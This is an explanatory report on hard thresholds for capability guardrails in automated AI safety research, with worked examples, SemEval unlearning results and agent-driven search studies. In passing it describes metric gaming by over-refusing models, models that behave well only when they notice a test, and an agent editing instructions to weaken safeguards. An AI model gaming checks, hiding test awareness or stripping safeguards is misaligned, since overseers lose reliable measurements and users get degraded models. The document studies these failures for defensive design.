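# Hard Thresholds on Guardrail Metrics in Automated AI Safety Research

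## What a guardrail threshold is and where safety research uses one

A guardrail metric is a measurement that has to stay within a stated limit, called the threshold, while someone tries to improve another score, called the objective. In AI safety research the objective is usually a safety score, such as how often a language model resists attempts to trick it into giving harmful advice. The guardrail metric usually measures whether the model is still useful, for instance by its accuracy on a general exam or its willingness to answer harmless requests. These thresholds matter more now that AI agents do some of the research, because a team of agents can try more than a hundred training methods in two days and leave a program to rank them. If the program ranks by safety score alone, it may put a ruined model at the top, even though a human researcher who chatted with that model would notice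 the problem within a minute.

If a safety score only counts harmful or forbidden answers, a useless model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) reports an example from unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular information without rebuilding it from scratch. Under one of the training rewards, a model with 0.5 billion parameters leaked nothing about the entities it was supposed to forget, but it also refused or dodged every prompt and scored zero on helpfulness. These results are medians over ten entities.

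A model can lose the information it was meant to unlearn because it has lost its other abilities too. *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Salas-Jimenez, López-Ponce et al., 2025) describes such a model, produced for an unlearning contest. The team trained a model further on the material it was supposed to lose, worked out how its weights had changed, and subtracted that change from the original weights. When asked for an invented person's Social Security number, the resulting model no longer gave it, but it had also lost the ability to answer a question and returned a string of disconnected words and syllables.

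### The problem in symbols, and a small case

The usual remedy is to write the task as a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise S(x) subject to R(x) ≥ τ

Here x is a candidate, meaning a training method or the model it produces. S(x) is its score on the objective, R(x) is its value on the guardrail metric, and τ (tau) is the threshold. For some guardrail metrics, such as the rate of refusals on harmless requests, lower is better. Negating both the metric and its limit puts these in the same form.

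R(x) can't be measured exactly, so a search uses an estimate, R̂(x) = R(x) + ε, where ε is the error from testing a model on a few hundred questions rather than on every question it might meet. The safety score has the same kind of error, but the error in R̂ can determine which candidates are eligible at all.

Suppose a starting model scores 60% on a general exam and a team will accept a loss of three points, so the threshold is τ = 57. A search finds four candidates.

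| Candidate | Safety score S | True exam score R | Slack, R − τ | Measured exam score R̂ | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 59.5 | +2.5 | 59.0 | pass |
| B | 68 | 57.4 | +0.4 | 57.9 | pass |
| C | 74 | 56.2 | −0.8 | 57.3 | pass |
| D | 90 | 31.0 | −26.0 | 30.5 | fail |

Slack is how far a candidate's guardrail value is inside the threshold, so negative slack means the candidate violates the threshold. A and B are feasible, meaning they are truly within the limit, but C and D are not. D is the model that refuses everything, or nearly everything, and it has the best safety score of the four but a very poor exam result.

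The gate is the check that turns a measured value into a pass or a fail. The table uses the simplest possible gate, which passes a candidate if R̂ is at least 57. This gate classifies D correctly. But C happened to draw a favorable set of questions, which added 1.1 points to its exam score and put it above the threshold. C is a false pass, and because it does better than B on safety, the search will return C instead of the correct answer, B.

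The constraint in this example is binding because it lowers the best achievable safety score. Loosening the limit from 57 to 56 would raise that score from 68 to 74. If B had the highest safety score of all four candidates, loosening the limit would change nothing. The leading candidates have little slack, which is typical because the best solutions to problems of this form tend to lie at the limit.

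### The automated search loop

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a search of this form that ran with very little human involvement. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, published the study. The researchers picked ten alignment failures, meaning ways in which a model behaves as its makers don't want it to:

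- sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions smuggled into a document or tool output)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal rather than doing what the user wants)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model (roughly two to seven billion parameters) that showed the failure and had room to improve. Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on that failure in parallel.

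At the start of a run, four other agents survey the literature and write up earlier methods as recipes. Each of the five researchers then repeats the same loop. It reads the survey and a leaderboard of everything tried so far, searches the web, ranks a few ideas and writes up the top one as a short paper without results. A monitor, also a Claude model, inspects the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that gets its training examples from the agent itself or from a stronger or larger model. An approved method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU.

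A separate evaluator then scores the trained model and returns the objective value, the result on each safety benchmark, and a pass or fail verdict on general capability. A fail disqualifies the method whatever its safety score. The results and code go to a shared forum, where the other four agents can build on them. The agent then starts its next attempt in a fresh session with a memory file of its earlier attempts. This cycle repeats for 48 hours or until progress stalls. The runs that Chen and colleagues chart for the ten failures contain 44 to 221 methods each.

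The objective is built from what they call headroom closed. For a safety benchmark b,

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. On one of the hallucination benchmarks the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that lifted it to about 0.79 would close half the gap. A model that has got worse gets a negative number. Each failure has three to five such benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. With three benchmarks at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 and the geometric mean is 0.40. If any benchmark sits at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't buy a high score on one safety test by sacrificing another.

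Nothing in that formula mentions arithmetic or general knowledge, though, and an agent could sacrifice those freely. Three further tests serve as the guardrail metrics:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects (a sample of 300)
- GSM8K, school-level maths word problems (200)
- IFEval, requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit (200)

A method has to satisfy three constraints. The thresholds are relative, in that the gate compares the trained model with the untrained one, using confidence intervals to allow for noise.

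In its summary of the work, Anthropic says a reason to guard capability is that safety training might make models refuse more tasks and so become less usable. The three tests only partly detect this. The evaluator scores MMLU by checking which of the letters A to D the model rates most probable as its next output, so a model that would refuse to write an answer could still do well. GSM8K and IFEval need written answers, so a model that refused everything would fail both. But they would miss a model that solves math problems and follows formatting instructions but has become reluctant to answer, say, medical questions.

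The objective itself also provides some protection. Each agent's briefing warns that refusing, hedging or always rejecting cannot raise the score, and the hallucination benchmark above checks that the answer is of some use. In later runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues added a direct guardrail by rejecting methods that increased refusals of harmless requests. They also rejected methods that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that accepted methods may still have damaged capabilities that the guardrails did not measure.

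### A fixed number: the SemEval-2025 unlearning task

A threshold can also be a plain number that everyone knows in advance. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports on the unlearning competition in SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing competitions. The organisers trained two open models, with seven billion and one billion parameters, to memorise invented stories, invented biographies full of personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams submitted code meant to make the models forget half of the documents and keep the other half. The organisers ran the code on documents the teams had not seen.

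Each entry's final score was the unweighted average of three numbers. The first, the task aggregate, combined twelve measures of how well the model had forgotten the one half and retained the other. The second measured resistance to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given document was in the training data; an entry got full marks if the attacker did no better than chance. The third was accuracy on MMLU.

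For the larger model, an entry had to score above 0.371 on MMLU to be eligible for the official leaderboard. The organisers set this threshold at 75% of the model's accuracy before unlearning, which they put at 0.494. They don't explain why they chose 75%. The threshold is also less precise than its three decimals suggest, since one competing team reported an original accuracy of 0.509, which would give a threshold of 0.382. The smaller model had no threshold because its MMLU accuracy was already close to random guessing before unlearning.

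The threshold's stated purpose was to keep out trivial solutions, and the organisers name gradient ascent as an example. This method reverses training on the documents to be forgotten and does nothing to preserve the model's other knowledge. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, list its results on the larger model. It scored 0 on the task aggregate because the model also lost the documents it should have kept. Its MMLU score was 0.269, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. But it scored 0.912 on membership inference, which raised its average to 0.394. The team that Ramakrishna and colleagues list fourth on that model had a lower average, 0.376, even though its MMLU score was still 0.485.

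MMLU had its own threshold in addition to counting for a third of the final score. Agrawal and Huang's own entry, under the team name SHA256, shows why the average was not enough.

| 7B model | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Slack against 0.371 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | −0.096 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA (winner) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | +0.072 | 0.706 |

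SHA256 had a higher final score than the winner, even though its MMLU accuracy was 0.168 lower. The final score averaged three measures, so the lower accuracy reduced it by only 0.056, while SHA256's lead on the other two measures added 0.061. An average lets an entry offset lost capability with large enough gains elsewhere, and a threshold prevents this. The organisers disqualified SHA256 on the larger model but let its entry stand on the smaller one, where it came second.

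Each team could submit up to five versions of its code. The organisers first excluded versions that ran over the time limit or lost too much of the model's general ability, then ranked each team by its best remaining version. It is unclear how many entries fell below the ability limit. Ramakrishna and colleagues mention "a handful of teams" without giving a count. Salas-Jimenez and colleagues report 14 valid participants on the larger model and 24 on the smaller, but the difference may include entries that dropped out for other reasons, such as running over the time limit.

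Their seventh-place version on the larger model had a final score of 0.380 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.446. Two of their other versions scored higher, at 0.399 and 0.406, but their MMLU accuracies of 0.247 and 0.269 were too low for either to count. Both used the weight-subtraction method, which had reduced the model to stray syllables.

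## Writing the constraint: what to measure, against what, and how much loss to allow

When the SemEval organisers required an MMLU score above 0.371, they chose to set a limit instead of relying on the average alone, to write it as a fixed number, to apply it to one general exam, and to let entries lose a quarter of the original accuracy. Anyone who writes a limit for an automated search has to make the same choices. If the search builds on its own earlier results, they must also decide which version to measure a new candidate's losses against. This question didn't arise in the contest because every entry started from the same model.

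### A limit or a combined score

A team can add the guardrail metric to the score instead of setting a limit on it, so the search maximises a single number. Suppose a starting model scores 60 on an exam, the team wants to keep the exam score at 57 or above, and a search returns three candidates.

| Candidate | Safety | Exam | Safety score if exam ≥ 57 | Weighted sum, half each | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
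| E | 66 | 58 | 66 | 62.0 | 61.9 |
| F | 80 | 50 | fail | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| G | 98 | 34 | fail | 66.0 | 57.7 |

The limit selects E, the weighted sum selects G and the geometric mean selects F. G lost 26 points on the exam, but under equal weights its 98 on safety more than offsets this. The geometric mean weighs losses in proportion, so halving one score cancels out doubling the other. This keeps G from being selected but not F, even though F lost 10 points on the exam.

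Different weights can put E ahead. If the exam counts for 65% of the sum, E beats F by 60.8 to 60.5. But the search will continue past these three candidates, and the next one might score 100 on safety and 40 on the exam, for a total of 61.0, which would put E behind again. A weight sets an exchange rate between safety points and exam points but no minimum exam score, and nobody knows beforehand how many safety points the search will find to trade for exam points.

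A limit makes sense for a loss that no gain elsewhere could justify. This one treats an exam score of 57 as no worse than 60, but it would reject a candidate with 56.9 on the exam and 95 on safety. A team that would be glad to have that candidate has set the limit too high, or should weigh exam points against safety points instead.

Chen and colleagues use a geometric mean for the safety benchmarks and set separate limits on capability loss. They couldn't simply include capability in the mean, because a method that left the exam score unchanged would have closed none of the gap to a perfect score, making its overall score zero.

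### A fixed number or an allowed loss

A fixed number can't drift, and anyone can check a candidate against it, but it suits only one model. The smaller SemEval model, for example, would have failed a limit of 0.371 before any unlearning. A limit on the loss from a reference, such as "at most three points below the starting model", can be used for different models. It needs to specify whether the loss is absolute or relative, because "a 3% loss" from 60 could mean 57 or 58.2.

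A limit set as a percentage of a raw score can also allow more loss than it appears to. Guessing alone earns about 0.25 on MMLU. The original model in SemEval scored 0.244 above that, and a model at the 75% limit scores only 0.121 above it. An entry could therefore lose about half of the original model's advantage over guessing and stay on the leaderboard.

Drug regulators also have to decide how much loss to allow. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers compare a new drug with an established one instead of a placebo, and the new drug passes if it isn't worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of such trials, regulators' guidance is to use the narrower of two margins, one that preserves a share of the established drug's effect, typically at least half, and one equal to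 the smallest difference that matters clinically.

For a guardrail metric, the equivalents would be a share of the model's above-chance ability and the smallest loss that users would mind. It helps to have both. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) points out that a drug can keep the required percentage of the old drug's effect and still fall below the smallest benefit worth having.

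The observational study also raises the possibility that researchers choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of a huge trial. AI teams face the same temptation. With 300 questions, the standard error for a model that gets 60% right is nearly three percentage points, so a one-point limit would need a much longer exam. A team that widens the limit to suit its exam should say so, because the wider limit reflects the testing budget rather than the loss users can tolerate.

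### One average or a limit per category

An average over several abilities can rise while one of them falls sharply. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a single system prompt used for six kinds of maths problem. One accepted rewrite raised average accuracy from 0.39 to 0.61 but lowered accuracy on simple geometry from 0.29 to 0.08. The other five kinds gained about 0.31 each. This prompt would have passed any limit on loss in the average but failed a limit of 0.05 on the loss in each category.

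Hamm and Zhang recommend a limit for each category only where the categories are safety checks, or tasks so different that a gain on one is no use to someone who needs the other. Their loops made smaller gains with such limits, and each category needs enough questions of its own to detect a loss. Chen and colleagues' MMLU sample has only about five questions per subject, far too few to detect a loss in any one subject. Losing all ability in one average-sized subject would lower a model's overall score by about a point. A designer can realistically guard only a handful of categories, and should pick the ones whose loss would do the most harm.

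### Shortcuts that need their own gate

The most important categories to guard are those where losses can improve the search's objective. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, shows this in a simulation of a lender's compliance screening. The software flags suspicious cases for human analysts, who review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they see nearly all the false alarms and few of the misses. Akhtyamov let a program adjust the screening rule and accept any change that reduced the visible errors. In 49 of 90 runs, the final rule missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one setting, the program reduced false alarms to the ideal rule's level by flagging very few cases, and the final rule missed 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, on average.

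When Chen and colleagues moved to two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, they added four gates against shortcuts of this kind to the existing capability limits. An automated audit called Petri held 548 adversarial conversations with each trained model, and a judge model rated the conversations for ten kinds of harm.

| Gate | Shortcut it blocks | What the gate measures |
|---|---|---|
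| Coherence | A model that babbles gives the judge nothing to object to | The share of conversations in which every reply is degenerate, meaning under three words long or with distinct words making up less than 40% of the total |
| Evaluation awareness | A model behaves well only when it recognises a test | A rating from 1 (no sign) to 10 (the model says unprompted that this is a test and how it can tell) |
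| No significant regression | A model gets worse on one kind of harm and better on the others | The harm score for each of the ten kinds, on the same conversations |
| Over-refusal | A model that refuses more looks safer on all ten kinds at once | A rating from 1 (no refusal, or a justified one) to 10 (the model refuses a plainly harmless request) |

The regression gate was necessary because the revised objective didn't distinguish between a kind of harm that stayed the same and one that got worse. There were ten kinds of harm, most of which the untrained models rarely showed, and the plain geometric mean would have been zero if even one didn't improve. Chen and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean over only the kinds that improved, then multiplied it by the share that improved. A model that closes 40% of the gap on each of nine kinds scores 0.9 × 40 = 36, whether the tenth stays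 the same or becomes far worse.

All four gates compare the trained model with the untrained one on the same audit and allow for sampling noise. This makes the over-refusal gate very strict, because the untrained models almost never refused without good reason. Its limits were 1.024 for GLM and 1.005 for Qwen on a ten-point scale. In both runs, most of the rejected submissions had failed this gate. An earlier experiment on jailbreaks shows how much refusing too often can raise a safety score. When the only safety benchmark in the objective was HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, methods that failed the over-refusal gate closed 80.1% of the gap on average, against 28.6% for methods that passed. Some of the trained models complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the gate required 58%.

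The gates can miss some failures. The coherence rule detects repetition and nearly empty output, but it would pass a stream of unrelated words if few of them repeated, leaving the capability tests to detect the problem. The awareness rating depends on what the model writes, so a model that recognised the test without mentioning it would also pass.

### The anchor

Chen and colleagues measure every candidate's losses relative to the untrained model. Many other automated loops measure them relative to the current version, since that is what the candidate would replace. Hamm and Zhang show that this choice determines whether small losses can add up.

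They study loops in which each accepted candidate goes into use and becomes the basis for the next one. Their general rule, TAME, takes its name from four settings: tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data. It accepts a candidate if both of these hold:

average(candidate) − average(current version) ≥ m

R̂_c(candidate) ≥ a_c − η, for every category c

Here m is the margin, the smallest gain in the measured average that counts as an improvement. R̂_c is the measured score in category c, and η (eta) is the tolerance, the loss that the rule allows there. The anchor a_c is the score from which the rule counts the loss, and it can be one of three things:

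- the current version's score, which can fall as well as rise
- the starting version's score, which never moves
- the record, meaning the highest score that any accepted version has reached, which can only rise

Suppose a system scores 60 on both arithmetic and reading, the tolerance is one point, and the margin is half a point. Each new candidate loses one point on arithmetic and gains two on reading, which raises the average by half a point. If the anchor is the current version, every candidate passes. After ten acceptances, reading is at 80 and the average has risen to 65, but arithmetic has fallen to 50 even though no step broke the one-point limit. If the anchor is the starting version, the first candidate passes with 59 on arithmetic and the second fails with 58, so the loss stops at one point.

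The record anchor behaves differently once a category has improved. In another of Hamm and Zhang's examples, category 1 starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.80. After that, each candidate lowers category 1 by 0.019, just inside the 0.02 tolerance, and raises category 2.

| Anchor | Final score, category 1 | Final score, category 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0.325 | 0.975 | 0.650 |
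| Starting version | 0.496 | 0.660 | 0.578 |
| Record | 0.781 | 0.135 | 0.458 |

The loosest anchor has the highest average, so a team that looked only at the average would choose it. The record anchor protects the gain in category 1 but blocks nearly all progress in category 2. Hamm and Zhang recommend usually anchoring to the starting version, and to the record in categories where a system must keep its gains.

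These examples assume exact scores. With measurement error, Hamm and Zhang prove that under the start anchor no category ever falls more than

η + 2ε̄

below its true starting level, where ε̄ is a bound on the error of any single measurement. The record anchor gives the same guarantee relative to the best level reached. The guarantee holds with high probability, for every version that the loop accepts and however many it accepts. The error counts twice because both the anchor and the candidate can be off. Say the starting version's true score is 80 but it measures 75, and a candidate's true score is 68 but it measures 73. With a tolerance of two points the candidate just passes, and the true loss is 12 points.

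The error term can be much larger than the tolerance. In simulations with a tolerance of 5 points and 1,200 questions per category, the guaranteed maximum loss was 19 points and the worst actual loss under the start anchor was 11. With 20,000 questions per category, those figures fell to 8 and 7, but at least one category still lost 50 points when the anchor was the current version. More precise measurement doesn't stop that drift, because each small loss is real and the rule allows it.

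Hamm and Zhang also tested the anchors on the prompt-rewriting task, with 15 runs of 50 decisions for each rule. They counted a category as lost if its accuracy fell more than 0.2 below its starting value under any accepted prompt. Under the two rules with no limit per category, 13 of 30 runs lost a category. None of the 45 runs with per-category limits did, whether the anchor was the start, the record or the current version. The experiment therefore shows the value of per-category limits but doesn't distinguish between the anchors. The current-version runs accepted only about four rewrites each, too few for losses to accumulate. The evidence against that anchor comes from simulations of 300 decisions in which categories conflicted strongly. It lost a category in 20–58% of those runs, compared with under 1% for the other two anchors.

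All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt. They still matter for a system in use throughout, because users would have encountered the worse versions. They matter less for a search like Chen and colleagues', which keeps only the winner. That search also has a fixed baseline, since each method trains the same untrained model. The baseline could still drift between projects if a team starts each search from the previous winner and measures losses against it.

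Medical researchers call this drift biocreep. Drug B passes a non-inferiority trial against drug A, then C passes against B, and after enough rounds the latest drug may be clearly worse than A or not work at all. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of eleven trials, one against a placebo and then ten against the standard drug of the day. Each new drug had to preserve half of the standard's effect. Biocreep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed constant and the analysis allowed for uncertainty about the standard: an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of series, and in under 1% in most settings. When the share of patients who could benefit shrank from trial to trial, this rose to as much as 16.3%. When the analysis also ignored that uncertainty, it reached 48%.

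So a moving anchor doesn't always cause a steady decline. In the basic simulation, a new drug became the standard only if it looked better than the old one, and the standard's true effect tended to go up and down. An automated search has less of this protection. If the guardrail metric trades off against the objective, winning candidates will tend to lose a little on that metric every time.

The remedies from medicine amount to anchoring comparisons to the starting point. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses trials of migraine drugs, calls for margins based at least partly on the original placebo-controlled data. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends using one consistent, high-quality comparator across a network of trials.

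Measuring the starting model accurately matters more when it is the fixed anchor. In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulation, the series that went wrong tended to begin with a trial that overestimated the first drug. For a guardrail metric, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the starting model, because that lowers the limit for every later candidate. The team only has to measure the starting model once, so it can use many more questions for that measurement than for each candidate. If the test or the grader changes partway through, the team should measure the starting model again.

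### Why the tolerance can't be zero

A gate that allows no loss will often reject a model that hasn't got worse. If an exact copy of the starting model takes a fresh exam, it will score below the original measurement about half the time by chance. If the gate requires no drop on three separate exams, the copy will pass all three only about one time in eight.

The problem is worse for a gate that checks individual cases. Akhtyamov's gate for the credit simulation required a change to reduce errors significantly and to turn no more than 0.5% of the current rule's correct cases wrong. Akhtyamov didn't set this limit at zero because random execution errors would have made it impossible to meet. The simulation flips the outcome of 2% of cases, and these are the same cases for every version of the rule. If the current rule is wrong about one of them, the flip makes its answer right. When a new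 version corrects the rule's mistake, the flip makes the answer wrong, and the gate records a regression. One fully correct repair "broke" 21 of 6,696 cases (0.31%) in this way.

Even a 0.5% tolerance was too strict for the biggest repairs, which change more answers and so are exposed to more random flips. In the hardest setting, the gate rejected the exactly correct rule 24 times, and only 5 of 10 runs recovered. With a 1% tolerance, all 10 recovered. No harmful change got through at either tolerance, so the experiment doesn't show how risky a loose tolerance is. Akhtyamov suggests scaling the tolerance to the noise expected on the cases a candidate changes. If a candidate changes 1,000 answers and noise flips 2% of outcomes, even a perfect repair should show about 20 regressions.

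The simulation did not include a language model, and answers change far more often in loops that do. Hamm and Zhang cite a finding that accepted edits broke 2.5% to 43% of the items the current version had already solved. A tolerance of 0.5% per item would have blocked all of those edits, including any worthwhile ones.

An outdated answer key can also make a correct change look like a loss. The credit simulation began with a change in the regulations, and Akhtyamov tried a gate that still scored cases by the old ones. It rejected all 8,490 candidates, including 470 that were exactly the correct rule. A guardrail test for safety training would have the same fault if it gave points for behaviour the training is meant to remove, such as agreeing with a user's false claim.

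### Losses that no score shows

A start anchor and a sensible tolerance protect only what the tests can detect. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) describes a loss that leaves every measured score unchanged. The paper studies agents that edit their own instructions in a simulated world of apps, where the agent's notes contain another user's working password. There were four written safeguards against using it. One labelled each note with its owner, and another required the agent to check a password against the requester's own. With the main model in the study, either of these two was enough to prevent misuse, so deleting one of them changed almost nothing that a gate could measure.

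In one run, a gate that checked for misuse on every relevant task in its batch accepted three such deletions in a row. The final instructions led to misuse in 2.5% of test runs, within the study's 5% limit. When So and colleagues gave the same instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it misused the password in 57.5% of runs because it had depended on safeguards that the stronger model could do without.

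Moving the anchor doesn't help here, because the candidate's score really is as good as the starting version's. Larger safety audits helped only partly. With 120 extra test runs for each version, none of six loops ended above the limit, but five were one deletion away from it.

So and colleagues tested two remedies that did preserve the spare safeguards. The simpler one is to freeze the safety text so that the search can't edit it. This kept misuse under the weaker model to 1.9%, although one agent added a tip elsewhere in its instructions that discouraged extra account checks. The other is to retest each candidate with each safeguard removed in turn and accept it only if it stays within the limit every time. In the notation used earlier, the constraint becomes R(x without safeguard i) ≥ τ for every i. None of six loops ended above the limit under this gate, while five of six did under a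 gate that checked only task success. Average misuse under the weaker model was 4% with this gate, compared with 48% with the task-success gate.

Most of these loops had deletions planted in them, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary search would remove a safeguard. The large increases in harm appeared only with weaker models. Two stronger models given the same stripped-down instructions misused the password in at most 5% of runs. The extra tests make the most sense for a team that expects to reuse a search's result with a different model, particularly a cheaper one.

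## Why the best solution sits at the limit

However a team writes a limit, an automated search will usually return a candidate that barely meets it. This happens even if every measurement is exact and no agent tries to cheat. The team should therefore expect to lose roughly as much on the guardrail metric as it allows.

### Trading slack for safety

Suppose a training method has a strength setting, and stronger training raises the safety score but costs points on a general exam. Let d be the number of exam points lost and S(d) the best safety score available at that loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. As an example, take

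S(d) = 1 − e^(−d/4), where d can be at most 5

| Exam points lost, d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score, S | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gain from the last point | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A candidate that loses 3 exam points has a safety score of 0.53 and can still lose 2 more. Stronger training would use those 2 points and raise the score to 0.71. The same is true of every candidate short of the limit, so the best permitted one has d = 5. Each additional point lost improves safety by less than the one before, but the search still continues to the limit because the problem as written doesn't penalize any loss up to that point.

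The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions generalise this argument. For the problem of maximising S(x) subject to R(x) ≥ τ, there must be a number λ (lambda), called the Lagrange multiplier, for which the best candidate x* meets four conditions.

| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| R(x*) ≥ τ | The candidate is within the limit. |
| λ ≥ 0 | Loosening the limit never lowers the best achievable score. |
| ∇S(x*) + λ∇R(x*) = 0 | No small change raises safety without lowering the guardrail metric, and the exchange rate between the two is λ. |
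| λ(R(x*) − τ) = 0 | Either the slack is zero or λ is zero. |

The symbol ∇ stands for the slopes of a function with respect to everything the designer can vary. The textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* calls conditions of this kind necessary, meaning that under certain assumptions every solution must meet them, but a candidate that meets them may not be the best. One assumption is that the functions are smooth, which is one reason to treat the result as a guide to real searches and not as a theorem about them.

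In the example, λ is the slope of S at the limit, ¼e^(−5/4), or about 0.07. It is how much safety would rise, per exam point, if the limit allowed slightly more loss. Allowing a whole extra point of loss would add slightly less, 0.063, because the curve keeps flattening.

The last condition also shows when a limit doesn't bind. If the best candidate has slack, λ must be zero, and the third condition then requires safety to have stopped rising at that candidate. Suppose training too hard eventually makes the model less safe, so that S(d) = d(6 − d)/9. This curve peaks at d = 3, so a limit of 2 would bind. A limit of 5 leaves the best candidate 2 points of slack, and raising the limit to 10 would not change the best candidate. A limit can also have no effect because the guardrail metric is unrelated to the objective, or because another limit stops the search first. When there are several limits,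 each has its own multiplier, which is zero if that limit has slack.

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) also finds the best solution at the limit, but without a smooth curve. Its system chooses among possible replies to a chatbot user, with helpfulness as the objective and risk as the guardrail metric. The system can pick at random with chosen probabilities, and the limit caps the average risk added compared with a safe refusal. Suppose the refusal scores zero on both measures, a fuller reply adds 10 units of helpfulness and 4 of risk, and the cap is 1. Giving the fuller reply a quarter of the time reaches the cap and averages 2.5 units of helpfulness, and giving it less often would lower that average.

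Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's general result is that if the best uncapped choice would exceed the cap, every best choice under the cap has an average risk exactly equal to it. This is because blending a little of the uncapped choice into any mixture below the cap would make the mixture more helpful, and a small enough amount would keep it within the cap. They also point out that choices at the cap are fragile. If two mixtures there are almost equally helpful, a tiny change in the scores can reverse their order, or put the better one over the cap so that the system falls back on refusing.

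An optimiser will use any room its limits leave, even after it has achieved what its designers wanted. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method for adjusting steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that developers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. As a side effect, a steering vector can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The method aims to restore those refusals while limiting false refusals and any weakening of the vector's intended effect. Where these limits leave room, the adjustment can push refusals of harmful requests above their original level.

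### Picking the best of many

An automated search can end at the limit even if it has no strength setting to turn up, because it tries many methods and keeps the best one that passes.

Suppose each candidate's loss is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20 exam points, the limit is 5, and safety always rises with loss. The winner is then the passing candidate nearest the limit. If k candidates pass, their losses divide the range from 0 to 5 into k + 1 gaps with the same average length. The winner's slack is the gap between its loss and the limit, so its expected value is 5/(k + 1) points.

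| Candidates tried | Typical number that pass | Expected slack of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 50 | 0.1 points |

The number of methods that pass varies from search to search. Accounting for this raises the first figure to about 0.9 and barely changes the second. Chen and colleagues' ten original runs had between 44 and 221 methods each. Under these assumptions, the winner would have about 0.4 points of slack in the smallest run and about 0.1 in the largest.

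Real methods also differ in quality, so a good one that loses 3 points may beat a poor one that loses 5. The winner then has room left under the limit, but perhaps not for long, because other agents can read its code and tune it. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues categorised, 63% included a component to keep the model near its original behaviour, for instance by mixing ordinary instructions into the training data. An agent can weaken that component to gain safety or strengthen it to recover capability. One agent working on sycophancy added a technique to the shared survey and described it as a way to "buy back capability margin".

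### Searching the edge on purpose

Optimisation researchers have built search methods around the tendency of the best solution to sit at the limit. An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions, combines and alters them at random, and keeps the better ones. Schoenauer and Michalewicz argued in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility* (1996) that these algorithms did badly on many constrained problems largely because they couldn't search precisely around the limit. They proposed searching only at the limit, because the best solution is so often there.

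One of their tests had 20 variables whose product had to be at least 0.75. They started from points where the product was exactly 0.75. Whenever the algorithm multiplied one variable by a random factor, it divided another by the same factor, so every new point stayed at the limit. All runs reached 0.80 on the objective, while an earlier evolutionary method that penalised violations had reached about 0.76. The earlier method used only 20,000 evaluations, though, while the new one ran for up to 4,000 generations of 30 candidates, which could mean as many as 120,000. A second test, on the surface of a sphere, also went well, but that problem required every solution to lie on the surface, so it isn't evidence about where solutions to problems with limits tend to fall.

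A search for safety methods can't easily copy this technique. Schoenauer and Michalewicz had an exact formula for their limit, so they could design search steps that stayed on it. No formula gives a model's exam score before training, and the measured score is noisy, so a search that aimed for the limit would put many of its candidates on the wrong side.

### The edge in two week-long searches

The clearest evidence from safety research comes from the larger runs by Chen and colleagues, on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Twelve agents worked on each model for seven days. The over-refusal gate rejected a submission only if the entire 95% confidence interval for its refusal rating was above the threshold.

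| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejections that included over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best passing safety score | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Best rejected safety score | 48.02 | 54.42 |
| Line for over-refusal | 1.024 | 1.005 |
| Winner's over-refusal rating, with interval | 1.047 [1.024, 1.071] | 1.015 [1.004, 1.030] |

On GLM, the winner's measured rating was worse than the limit, and only the bottom of its interval reached it. A submission with an interval that wide could have a rating of up to 1.047 and still pass, and the winner's rating was exactly 1.047. The Qwen winner's rating was also worse than the limit, and the bottom of its interval cleared the limit by 0.001. Either winner could easily have failed on a fresh set of conversations.

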